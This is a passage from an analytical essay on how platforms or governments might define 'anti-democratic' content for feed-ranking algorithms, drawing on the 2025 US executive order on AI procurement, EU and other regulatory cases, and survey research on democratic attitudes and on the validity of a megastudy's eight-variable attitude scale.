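Governments have more freedom when they buy technology than when they regulate it. President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

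The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what is not neutral, calling it a destructive ideology that includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Kreiss and McGregor's account of democracy depends on the claim that racial hierarchy is built into American institutions. A developer that trained a model to treat their account as settled would risk breaking the order's neutrality principle, but Kreiss and McGregor would say that a model that ignored racial hierarchy wasn't neutral either.

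Supporters of the order can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and vendors can comply partly by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month, though, Trump also ordered the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs", a directive that reaches well beyond government purchases.

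The July order doesn't apply to social media feeds, but it could affect them indirectly. A developer might adjust a general model to win federal contracts and sell the same model to an operator that uses it to score posts.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the government specifies | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms in the EU | Categories of risk and a duty to reduce them | What counts as harm to civic discourse |
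| Texas law of 2021 | The largest social media platforms | A ban on demotion by viewpoint | Ranking by any other standard |
| US executive order of July 2025 | Developers selling language models to federal agencies | Two principles, with examples of ideology | How developers meet the principles |

### Opponents as a threat to democracy

People in office gain when their opponents lose readers, so they have a motive to define the opposition as a danger. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should be most suspicious when those in power block the channels through which voters could replace them. Voters can usually correct a bad policy at the next election, but they may never correct one that changes what they hear about the opposition.

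Two days after the March on Washington in August 1963, a senior FBI official described Martin Luther King in a memo as a danger to national security. If the government had been able to decide then what counted as democratic in a feed, the civil rights movement might well have been among the first to lose reach, even though King and his allies were demanding the vote for people whose states had denied it to them.

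More recently, a 2019 Singapore law let ministers order corrections to false statements when this serves the public interest, which includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. Within weeks of first using the law, ministers had sent orders to an opposition politician and an opposition party. In the government's defense, the original posts usually stay up beside the correction, and recipients can appeal to the courts. A downranked author has neither protection unless someone tells her that her post was downranked.

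Even politicians acting in good faith may look for threats to democracy among foreigners or their opponents before they look among their own supporters. Becker describes how American lawmakers from both parties welcomed a feature on X that shows which country an account operates from, because it fitted their concern about foreign propaganda. In the comment sections he studied, however, domestic users produced most of the antisemitic material.

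Romania is a harder case. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had won. Quaritsch recounts that the intelligence services had uncovered a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts. Supporters of the ruling thought it rescued the election from covert manipulation, while critics thought the establishment had cancelled a result it disliked. The DSA did not cause the annulment, but the case suggests that public authority is easier to defend when it targets covert coordination than when it targets anti-democratic attitudes. Investigators can check whether thousands of accounts secretly acted together and apply the same rule whichever candidate benefits. To enforce a rule against anti-democratic attitudes, officials would have to judge the opinions of Georgescu's supporters.

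European officials work under constraints that Singapore's ministers and the FBI of 1963 largely lacked. The Commission must respect the EU's charter of fundamental rights, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and no national government controls it. An accusation of censorship doesn't by itself show that these protections have failed. According to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Kommission*, a German news report, the US government called the fine on X censorship and banned several Europeans from entering the country, even though the fine was for a lack of transparency.

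But the Commission has been secretive about its own work. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recounts that the Commission didn't publish its decision against X, and that the US House of Representatives did so in January 2026. When Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why the Commission hadn't published it, it answered in part that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. A public authority has a better claim than a company to set limits on feeds because people can inspect and challenge what it does, so withholding its reasons weakens that claim.

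Officials could avoid much of the danger by regulating procedure. They could require a company to disclose its definition, tell authors why their posts were demoted, and test whether the definition disadvantages one side, without dictating what the company counts as anti-democratic. Becker recommends a similar approach, with independent audits that don't prescribe what the algorithm should show. But the more strictly a law limits officials to procedure, the more of the definition it leaves to the company, and the reason for involving public authorities was that the company lacks the standing to decide.

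## Whether people agree on what is anti-democratic

It would matter much less who defines "anti-democratic" if people already agreed on what it means. A company, a regulator or a group of scholars could write down the shared definition, and a panel of citizens would only confirm it. If people don't agree, whoever writes the definition is choosing for people who would have defined it differently.

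Suppose a governor bans a protest outside the state capitol. One citizen thinks democracy is about elections and gives protest no special place in it. Another values protest but thinks the governor broke no democratic rule because he was preventing a riot. A third admits that the ban was undemocratic but will vote for him anyway because he cut taxes. In the ranking formula, a dispute over principles affects the list of variables, a dispute over whether an act breaks them affects the ratings r_k, and a dispute over how much a breach matters affects the weights w_k and the coefficient λ. People agree far more about the principles than about the other two.

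### Which principles belong to democracy

In late 2020, the political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan asked about 3,300 Americans which of eight features of democracy mattered most. They most often chose free and fair elections, the freedom to assemble and speak, and an equal chance to influence policy (Krishnarajan 2022, *Rationalizing Democracy*). In February 2021, he put a similar question to more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. This list included two outcomes, a healthy economy and redistribution from rich to poor, but only a small minority chose either. A clear majority chose a procedure, most often free and fair elections.

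Jonathan Chu, Scott Williamson and Eddy Yeung described invented countries to people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States and asked how democratic each one was. Their paper, *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (2024), found that elections and civil liberties influenced the answers most.

The survey scale behind the democratic attitude model assumes two parties, which matters for operators outside the United States. Denmark has about a dozen parties in parliament, so "the opposing party" doesn't identify any one of them. A definition based on elections and civil liberties would be easier to apply across countries.

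Americans also mostly reject specific breaches when a pollster names them. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues analysed a year of weekly polls in *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024). Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don’t* (2024) reports that 8.8% of Republicans and 9.2% of Democrats supported having fewer polling stations in areas dominated by the other party. The most popular breach, censoring partisan media, had just under 20% support. Support for partisan murder was 1.7%, although survey answers about violence have their own problems. The Polarization Research Lab, which ran the polls, later found in its *Election 2024 Report* that support for such breaches did not change around the election.

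The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* is much gloomier, reporting that nearly two-thirds of Americans support or are neutral towards at least one antidemocratic practice. Both results can be true because Holliday and colleagues' percentages are for one practice at a time, while the two-thirds figure includes everyone who fails to oppose at least one practice on a list. If the list had ten practices and each person had an independent 10% chance of not opposing each of them, about 65% of people would fail to oppose at least one. Real answers aren't independent, but the example shows how small minorities on each practice can add up to a majority.

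The Conversation reports that people who are neutral about antidemocratic positions don't punish candidates who take them. This is a bigger problem for elections than for defining what is anti-democratic, because someone with no opinion on closing polling stations isn't proposing a different idea of democracy.

The agreement also covers only part of the eight-variable list. It supports counting violence and attacks on elections, courts or the press as anti-democratic. None of these studies asked whether it is anti-democratic to distrust strangers or avoid friendships with supporters of the other party, and none of the eight features on Krishnarajan's American list concerns how citizens feel about their opponents.

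### Whether a particular act breaks them

Krishnarajan asked Americans what mattered most in a democracy, then had them read short descriptions of an unnamed senator's behaviour. In one, the senator held a press conference and argued for either extending or abolishing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. In another version, the senator also barred all journalists from newspapers on the other side of the debate. Other breaches of democratic norms included promising a lobby group a veto over immigration laws in return for donations, and proposing to ban opponents' protests. Krishnarajan randomly varied whether the policy was left-wing or right-wing and whether the senator committed a breach. Respondents then rated how the senator's behaviour affected American democracy, on a five-point scale from "much less democratic" to "much more democratic".

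The table shows how many respondents chose the harshest judgement.

| Respondents | Ordinary act by the other side | Breach by the other side | Breach by their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 46% | 62% | 36% |
| Right-wing | 48% | 51% | 27% |

Both groups were more likely to condemn an ordinary act by the other side than a real breach by their own. Among right-wing respondents, adding a breach to a left-wing act raised the share who condemned it by only three percentage points.

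Respondents also explained their answers in writing. Those whose judgements followed the policy tended to write about immigration, taxes or what was good for the country. The others wrote more about speech, protest and voting. Krishnarajan concludes that many people who accept undemocratic behaviour persuade themselves that it is democratic, rather than knowingly giving up democracy for a policy they like.

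Krishnarajan's main question may exaggerate the problem. It covers the effect of everything the senator did, so someone who sincerely thinks that wider health insurance makes citizens more equal could consistently call the press conference good for democracy. He anticipated this and also asked how the act affected the feature of democracy that each respondent had already named as most important, such as whether people can assemble and speak freely. The bias persisted, even when the senator had violated that feature.

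He estimates that 66% of Americans fail to see a breach by their own side as less democratic than an ordinary act by the other side. This figure needs more caution because it counts everyone in the parts of the left–right scale where the average answer shows no such difference. Some individuals in those groups probably did see one.

The bias appeared in most of the other countries, with exceptions such as Israel, where the results were inconsistent. In most countries, more than half of the people who agreed with the policy didn't acknowledge that the breach was undemocratic. The share was generally lower in more democratic countries, but still high in France and the United States.

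An operator that asks people to judge posts would have to deal with this bias. If a panel had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing members who judged breaches as the American respondents did, it would condemn left-wing breaches 43.5% of the time and right-wing ones 44.5% of the time, so the biases would nearly cancel out. If 70% of the members were left-wing, the figures would be 40.5% and 51.5%, and equally serious breaches would get different scores. Balance would be less effective at protecting ordinary politics, because at least 23% of the balanced panel's judgements of an ordinary act would still be the harshest one.

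### How experts and citizens judge the same elections

When people judge real events, they also disagree about facts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, surveyed 568 fellow experts and 2,750 members of the public in July 2026. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the percentage of each group who thought the United States mostly or fully met certain standards.

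| Standard | Experts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are free of pervasive fraud or manipulation | 81% | 62% | 25% |
| All adults have an equal opportunity to vote | 60% | 56% | 80% |
| All votes have equal impact | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| District boundaries don't favour one party | 4% | 13% | 32% |

The respondents in the table disagree about what is wrong with American elections, though they could all share the principle that elections should be free and fair. In the same survey, 32% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said the country had unfair, tilted elections and weak checks on those in power. The table suggests that many of these Republicans were thinking of fraud and many of these Democrats of obstacles to voting, so the equal percentages may not reflect agreement.

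Evidence can settle some disputes about what is anti-democratic. Bright Line Watch notes that President Trump has kept making unsupported claims of widespread fraud, and the share of Republicans who think elections are free of such fraud has halved since February 2025. Someone who posts that an election was stolen may believe she is defending democracy, but a platform operator can check whether the claim is true without first choosing a theory of democracy.

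Other disputes are harder to settle because they concern what is fair. In states where Republicans had tried to redraw congressional districts outside the usual ten-year cycle, 33% of Democrats considered their state's legislative districts fair, compared with 80% in states where Democrats had tried it. Among Republicans, the figures were 48% where Democrats had tried it and 86% where Republicans had. People may be right that a map drawn by their opponents treats them unfairly. But both groups also rated districts as fairer where their own party had attempted a change than where nobody had, which is hard to explain without some favouritism.

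The experts agreed with one another more. They overwhelmingly disapproved of redrawing districts mid-decade, and nine in ten saw a threat to democracy in a Supreme Court ruling that lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies. This agreement makes it easier for experts to write a definition, but it doesn't show that the public shares their views.

Other questions covered "constitutional hardball", meaning tactics that are legal but break with established norms. Experts strongly supported statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico and rejected most other tactics on the list. Statehood for Washington would almost certainly add two Democratic senators. Experts can defend it as giving more citizens an equal vote, but a conservative could reasonably doubt their neutrality. Estlund thinks an expert's claim to authority must overcome this kind of doubt.

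Public opinion also shifts with events. In February and March 2026, Republicans rated American democracy at 64 out of 100 and Democrats at 45. By July the ratings were 59 and 50. Simonovits (2024) finds that supporters of whichever party holds the presidency have favoured expanding executive power since at least George W. Bush's second term. If an operator based its definition on polls about current events, the definition might change whenever the presidency did.

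### How much a breach matters

Even people who agree that an act is undemocratic may disagree about how much to sacrifice to stop it. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked 1,691 American voters to make 16 choices, each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age and other characteristics. In some pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as that a governor from the candidate's party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The survey scale that Jia and colleagues adopted contains a nearly identical item.

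Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of respondents normally supported their own party's candidate, and 54.8% still did when that candidate took an undemocratic position. So only about 13% of the candidate's usual supporters in the party switched sides.

Graham and Svolik describe the choice with a formula that resembles a ranking objective. In slightly simplified notation, a candidate's value to a voter is

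value = − Σ a_k · (x_k − c_k)² − δ · M

Here x_k is the voter's preferred policy on issue k, c_k is the candidate's policy, and a_k is how much the issue matters to the voter. M is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. The penalty δ sets how much voters will give up of the other things they want for the sake of democracy, which is roughly the role λ plays for a feed. When Graham and Svolik put the main considerations on a common scale, democracy had 18% of the weight, compared with 33% for social policy, 27% for economic policy and 22% for party.

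They also estimated that voters penalize a breach 48% less when the candidate belongs to their own party. A breach that lowers an opposing candidate's appeal by 10 points would lower their own candidate's by only about 5. Democrats and Republicans had this double standard to about the same degree. *Democracy Hypocrisy* (Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre, 2024), a Democracy Fund report, likewise found that support for democracy is strong in the abstract but softer when questions are specific.

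An operator can't set the weights for a democracy score from these results alone, because votes reflect everything people dislike about a candidate. Candidates lost 16.1 percentage points for wanting to prosecute journalists, 14.1 for ignoring court rulings, and 10.2 for banning protests, with few differences between the parties. That is some evidence against counting every breach equally. But the same voters punished tax evasion and extramarital affairs even more severely, and adultery is not worse for democracy than prosecuting journalists.

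A real election in Montana gave similar results. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in a 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, assaulted a reporter the evening before election day. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by about six points.

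Krishnarajan interprets such loyalty differently from Graham and Svolik. They think voters mostly recognise a breach and tolerate it, while he thinks many don't see it as a breach at all. Graham and Svolik asked respondents to rate the practices one to three weeks before the candidate choices, and the vast majority called them undemocratic. Using each person's own ratings in the formula hardly changed the results. This is good evidence that voters consider such practices undemocratic in general. But someone who called closing polling stations undemocratic may still have found a reason, by the time she chose a candidate, to think her own candidate's plan was different.

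An operator would face different disputes under the two interpretations. If people knowingly tolerate breaches, they might accept the ratings r_k and argue only about the weights and λ. If they reinterpret each breach as it comes up, they will dispute the ratings too, even after agreeing to the rules behind them.

### What people want feeds to promote

People seem to agree more readily about what a feed should promote. For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) surveyed 511 Americans, matched to the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational content to spread instead. Their answers depended only weakly on their politics.

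This supports changing engagement ranking and weakens the claim that feeds simply give people what they want. But words such as "accurate" and "divisive" leave room for the disagreements in the Bright Line Watch survey. A Republican who believes that fraud is common and a Democrat who doesn't can both ask for accurate posts about elections but want opposite posts promoted.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about particular posts. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement algorithm promoted more posts that were emotional and hostile to the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but may also have favoured views that users already held. Asking people which posts they want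 can therefore make a feed less hostile without producing agreement on which posts are fair.

Neither survey asked whether a platform should score posts as anti-democratic. Someone may want less outrage in her feed and still object to a company judging her opinions.

### Agreement on a rule and agreement on a post

A societal objective function scores each post, so it requires agreement on particular posts, or at least on how to derive scores from principles. The principle that elections should be free and fair doesn't determine the score of a post that claims criminals are stuffing ballot drop boxes and demands the boxes' removal. The post's author thinks she is protecting the vote, while a reader who knows that the boxes are secure may see an attempt to make voting harder. Most of the evidence of broad agreement comes from poll questions that leave out such details.

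Defenders of a shared definition can reasonably reply that people can agree on a rule while disputing how it is applied. Football fans accept the offside rule, dispute many of the decisions, and want a referee who doesn't care which team wins. Similarly, people could agree on a rule before they know whose posts it will catch, and the operator could then apply it without consulting the side that benefits. Krishnarajan's results make this approach more attractive, because they show how badly partisans judge their own side's breaches.

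Relying on public agreement works best when the rule describes something a stranger could recognise, such as a call to stop a group from protesting. It also requires people to accept decisions against their own side, which they may find hard if they don't see the breach. Agreement about elections and civil liberties can't justify rules about attitudes on which nobody has shown that people agree. An operator that downranked calls to close polling stations in the other party's areas could fairly claim to be applying a widely shared standard, since only about 9% of either party supports such closures. If it also downranked posts that accused a court of exceeding its powers or urged readers not to befriend the other party's voters, it would be relying on its own judgement or that of whoever wrote its codebook.

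## What the survey scale measures, and whether disliking the other party belongs in it

The eight-variable list gives the same name to wanting fewer polling stations in the other party's areas and to not wanting its voters as friends. The researchers who measured these attitudes gave them different names. They wanted to know which short exercises make Americans less hostile to the other party, which make them less willing to break democratic rules, and whether the same exercises do both.

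*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports a megastudy, an experiment that tests many treatments at once with the same questions and control group. An open call brought in 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries, and a panel of 29 academics and practitioners helped the team choose 25. In one treatment, participants watched pairs of British people bond despite their political disagreements. In another, they guessed how much the other party's supporters favoured undemocratic actions, then learned that support was quite low. The 32,059 participants identified with or leaned towards one of the two main parties. They came from opt-in internet panels, with quotas that roughly matched each party's supporters on characteristics such as age and education.

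### The eight variables and their questions

The table paraphrases one question for each variable. The averages come from about 5,600 people in the control group who saw no treatment. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more of the attitude named in the first column. The groups in the last column come from an earlier working paper, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022), *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes*.

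| Variable | Sample question | Average | Group in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warm or cold do you feel towards the other party's supporters? | 68.1 | Partisan animosity |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party refuse to accept elections it loses? | 26.5 | Anti-democratic attitudes |
| Support for partisan violence | Is violence by your side justified if the other party wins more races next time? | 10.8 | Anti-democratic attitudes |
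| Support for undemocratic candidates | Would you vote for your party's candidate after hearing that the candidate wants the party to reject lost elections? | 52.5 | Anti-democratic attitudes |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Would you like representatives of the two parties to work together? | 20.9 | Cohesion aversion |
| Social distrust | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 | Cohesion aversion |
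| Social distance | How comfortable are you with close friends from the other party? | 30.7 | Cohesion aversion |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Did the other party's candidate lawfully win the presidency in 2016 (for Democrats) or 2020 (for Republicans)? | 51.6 | Politically biased judgments |

Jia and colleagues print a similar table, but three of their sample questions are in the wrong rows. The question about trusting people appears beside opposition to bipartisan cooperation, the one about friends beside social distrust, and the one about representatives working together beside social distance. The definitions are in the right rows, so this is probably just a slip in preparing the table, but anyone who copied the questions from the table would measure the wrong attitudes.

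Two of the averages look more alarming than they are. On the candidate questions, 50 means that a respondent is equally likely to vote for either party's candidate. So a loyal Republican who becomes undecided because her candidate wants to ignore the courts still scores 50 out of 100 for supporting undemocratic candidates. All four questions on this scale describe a candidate who has proposed breaking democratic rules, so the score can't separate tolerance of the proposal from ordinary party loyalty. Graham and Svolik could separate them by comparing candidates with and without such a proposal.

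The score for politicized facts has a different problem, which is that ignorance can look like bias. Respondents rate how likely certain statements are to be true, and someone who has no idea can answer 50%. If everyone did that, the average would be 50, close to the 51.6 that the team found. Three of the four statements for Democrats concern poverty, deportations and unemployment under Donald Trump. Neither ignorance of the unemployment figures nor bias about them is obviously an attitude towards democracy.

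### How the list came about

Voelkel explains in Tech Policy Press' *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy* that the team considered which outcomes were most worth studying and settled on partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Submitted treatments could target any of these three, and the team preregistered its analysis of them all. It also measured other attitudes it considered potentially problematic for a healthy democracy, five of which make up the rest of the list. According to the published accounts, the 29 advisers helped choose treatments, so the core team seems to have chosen the outcomes itself.

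The survey covered more than eight attitudes, and Voelkel and colleagues explain in the working paper how they chose which to keep when comparing outcomes. They kept an attitude only if it was potentially problematic for democracies, its questions formed a reliable scale, and at least one treatment reduced it. They left out extreme policy views and voting intentions because these aren't necessarily bad for democracy, and resistance to COVID vaccination because no treatment reduced it.

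They also left out opposition to democratic reform, which covered automatic voter registration, photo identification at the polls, postal voting and independent commissions to draw electoral districts. People's answers to those four questions weren't consistent enough to form a scale. Social distrust stayed in, although the survey measured it with a single question, so this test couldn't apply to it. These rules are reasonable for a study of what changes attitudes, but they don't establish what belongs in a definition of democracy, because an attitude can be a serious threat even if no ten-minute exercise reduces it.

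In their published study, Voelkel and colleagues define antidemocratic attitudes much more narrowly than the full list, as support for actions that undermine fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties, or that involve political violence. They explicitly exclude opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of facts, though they think both matter for how well American democracy works. The study's title lists partisan animosity separately. Another American survey, the *Election 2024 Report*, also lists animosity, antidemocratic norms and political violence separately.

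The megastudy reports a separate result for each of the eight variables and doesn't add them up, but Jia and colleagues describe them as variables that the megastudy combined into a measure. The mistake is understandable, because the working paper's title uses the phrase "democratic attitudes" for all of them, and its text at one point counts opposition to bipartisanship as anti-democratic when its table does not. But the single total and its name come from the feed researchers, so an operator that uses the total can't cite the megastudy as a test of it.

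### What it would take for the scale to be valid

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. This differs from reliability, which means only that its questions produce consistent answers. The four questions about violence have a reliability of 0.95 out of a possible 1, but they could still be measuring something else. Researchers therefore look for several kinds of evidence of validity, and the eight variables do well on some of them.

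Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the concept and leave out what doesn't belong. If the concept is opposition to democracy, the eight variables omit some of it and include much that lies outside it. The four questions about undemocratic practices cover elections, courts and the press but not bans on protests, although the Americans in Krishnarajan's survey put the freedom to assemble and speak near the top of their list. Social distrust doesn't belong in the measure, because a person who is wary of strangers may be fully committed to elections and courts.

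Different measures of the same thing should agree, a property called convergent validity. The megastudy tested this for partisan animosity by using a feeling thermometer and also giving participants 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away 17.6 cents on average. Treatments that increased reported warmth also increased giving, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Reported warmth therefore seems to carry over into behavior, at least when acting on it costs only a few cents.

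Measures of different things should not correlate strongly, a property called discriminant validity. In the control group, people who supported undemocratic practices also tended to support violence, with a correlation of 0.60. But animosity toward the other party had a correlation of only −0.05 with support for undemocratic practices and −0.20 with support for violence. People who disliked the other party more were, if anything, slightly less likely to approve of violence against it. The scales therefore measure different attitudes and can be used separately. This is a problem for combining them into a single score, because how much someone dislikes the other party barely predicts whether she would support undemocratic practices, such as her own party closing polling stations.

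If a scale of support for undemocratic candidates has predictive validity, it should help forecast who votes for one. Voelkel and colleagues mention that nearly 300 candidates who had denied or questioned the 2020 result won Republican nominations in 2022, so a researcher could check whether Republicans in those districts who scored high on the scale were more likely to vote for them than Republicans who scored lower. The megastudy did not do this. It surveyed some participants again after about two weeks, which shows how long a change in answers lasts but not whether the answers predict behaviour.

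Defenders of the single score can reply to the weak correlations that some indexes add up things that needn't go together. A measure of neighbourhood deprivation might combine unemployment, damp housing and distance from a doctor, even if places with damp houses have plenty of doctors. Similarly, an operator could say that animosity and support for violence are separate harms, and that a post promoting both is worse than a post promoting one. This position is coherent, but it means the data can't justify including any item, so the operator has to explain why each one is a harm that deserves the name "anti-democratic".

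A single total also doesn't show whether a post scored high for violence or for distrust.

### How many people really support violence

Support for violence is the item on the list that hardly anyone would dispute, but it is one of the hardest to measure. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues (2022) identify two causes of inflated figures in surveys where between 8% and 40% of Americans appeared to support it. First, "violence" is vague, so one respondent may be thinking of a shove at a protest and another of murder. Second, some respondents click without reading. Because almost any random answer counts as some support, these responses can greatly inflate the figure when true support is low.

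Westwood and colleagues measured support for political violence in four survey experiments with 4,904 people. They described specific violent acts and asked simple questions about the stories to find out who had paid attention. Their median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% for earlier estimates. Under generous assumptions about what inattentive people really think, they put the upper limit at 6.86%. Nearly everyone wanted the attackers to face criminal charges.

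Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose surveys had produced some of the higher figures, replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022). They argued that support depends on circumstances. A person who condemns an unprovoked attack in a news story may still accept violence if the other side starts it, and a question about a single attack will miss that. Westwood and colleagues answered that surveys are poor at measuring attitudes that so few people hold.

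Both sides have a point, because they measure somewhat different things. Kalmoe and Mason's general questions may reveal a willingness that would matter only in a crisis, while Westwood's stories better show how many people approve of a recognisable assault today. For estimating how many of a platform's users support political violence, Westwood's figures are the safer guide.

The megastudy's violence scale closely follows the general approach. In the questionnaire that Voelkel and colleagues published with the working paper, two of the four questions ask about "violence" without defining it. The other two are about sending threatening messages to party leaders and frightening people online, which are serious but aren't physical attacks. The team excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, one of which asked what a short article had been about. The scale's average of 10.8 out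 of 100 doesn't mean that 10.8% of people support violence, because many low scores can produce the same average as a few high ones.

Even a little inattention can distort correlations as well as averages. Suppose that 90% of respondents answer carefully and average 5 on violence and 70 on animosity, with no correlation between the two. The other 10% leave every slider at the midpoint of 50, so they appear both more violent and friendlier than the rest. Given the spread of scores in the control group, this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, almost exactly what the team found. The attention checks make 10% seem high, so this may not be the explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to conclude that people who dislike their opponents are really more peaceful.

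### Whether animosity weakens support for democracy

Disliking the other party might still belong on the list if it led people to stop supporting democratic rules. Many scholars have assumed that it does, which is plausible because people who despise the other party's voters may not want that party to govern even when it wins.

Jon Kingzette, James Druckman and colleagues (2021) provide the best-known evidence in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*. They used nationally representative surveys from 2012 and 2019 to compare people who felt very differently about the two parties with people who didn't. In 2019, under a Republican president, the more polarized Republicans were less supportive of constitutional protections, but the more polarized Democrats were more supportive. In 2012, under a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. Kingzette and colleagues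 attribute this mostly to partisans taking cues from their leaders, who favor checks on power more when the other party holds it.

Partisan animosity is correlated with support for constitutional protections, but the direction of the correlation depends on which party holds the presidency. If the relationship were causal, a feed that reduced animosity among supporters of the party out of power might also weaken their support for those protections. Surveys of this kind can't show causation, however, because people who follow politics closely may be both more hostile and more likely to repeat what their leaders say.

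Experiments can test the causal claim by changing how people feel about the other party and then asking about democracy. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood did this in five experiments, reported in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023). They used several methods to make people feel warmer or colder toward the other party, including a game in which a partner from that party was either generous or stingy with money. The change in feelings was about as large as three decades of growth in American polarization. It affected how people felt about dealing with opponents personally, but had no detectable effect on support for democratic norms or on whether voters overlooked the failings of their own party's politicians.

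An earlier team led by Voelkel, which also included Druckman, reached a similar result in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2023). Its experiments, with 8,385 participants in total, used three methods already known to reduce hostility: correcting false beliefs about the other party, asking people to think about friends who support it, and showing leaders of the two parties getting along. All three reduced hostility again, but the team found no compelling evidence that they reduced support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, or willingness to put party before democracy.

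These experiments are more persuasive than the surveys are about what would happen if an operator made people less hostile. They are weaker evidence about hostility that builds up over twenty years, which might change what people will accept in ways a brief exercise can't reverse.

### What 25 treatments add

The megastudy is more informative than either earlier set of experiments because it tested so many treatments. If animosity drives support for undemocratic practices, the treatments that reduce animosity most should also tend to reduce that support most. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics who study polarization to predict the results. Their forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 between the treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on support for undemocratic practices, and also 0.46 between effects on animosity and effects on support for violence. The actual correlations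 were 0.25 and −0.02.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced animosity, by up to 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by up to 5.8 points, and only five reduced support for violence, by up to 2.8. Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, and three of those reduced animosity. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3. That increase came from the most conservative Republicans, who may have objected to the video's footage of the attack on the Capitol.

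These results show how a single score can go wrong. One treatment told participants that news media create polarization to attract an audience, and that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" that rejects polarization. Another corrected false beliefs about how undemocratic the other party's supporters are. The table gives estimates from the working paper's supplement, in points on each 100-point scale.

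| Variable | "Exhausted majority" message | Corrected beliefs about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Undemocratic practices | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| Partisan violence | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Undemocratic candidates | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| Social distrust | −3.8 | −2.5 |
| Social distance | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | −1.9 | −2.2 |
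| Sum | about −23 | about −26 |

The first treatment made people slightly more willing to let their party ignore courts and reject elections, while the second made them much less willing. The two look almost equally good for democracy when judged by total score, so an operator that tracked only that score would hardly notice the difference.

The correlations are imprecise because each rests on only 25 treatments. If these were a random sample of possible treatments, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 would run from about −0.16 to 0.59, which includes both zero and the 0.46 that the academics expected. The interval for violence would run from about −0.41 to 0.38, so a link as strong as they predicted looks unlikely. The megastudy therefore doesn't prove that animosity is unrelated to support for undemocratic practices, but it does show that an exercise can greatly reduce animosity without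 reducing that support.

One result also supports keeping animosity on the list. Treatments that reduced it tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates too, with a correlation of 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues consider such support a critical threat because voters can discourage politicians from breaking the rules by refusing to elect them. They suggest that people who despise the other party are reluctant to punish their own candidate because doing so helps the other side. If so, reducing hostility would remove one reason to excuse a candidate who breaks the rules.

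But the result may partly reflect the questions' design, which makes respondents choose between the two parties. Someone who feels warmer towards the other party may be more willing to vote for it whether or not her own candidate has done anything wrong. The effect also seems to require a large change in feelings. Apart from two treatments that directly addressed threats to democracy or false beliefs about undemocratic opponents, only the four that reduced animosity most, by at least nine points, significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates.

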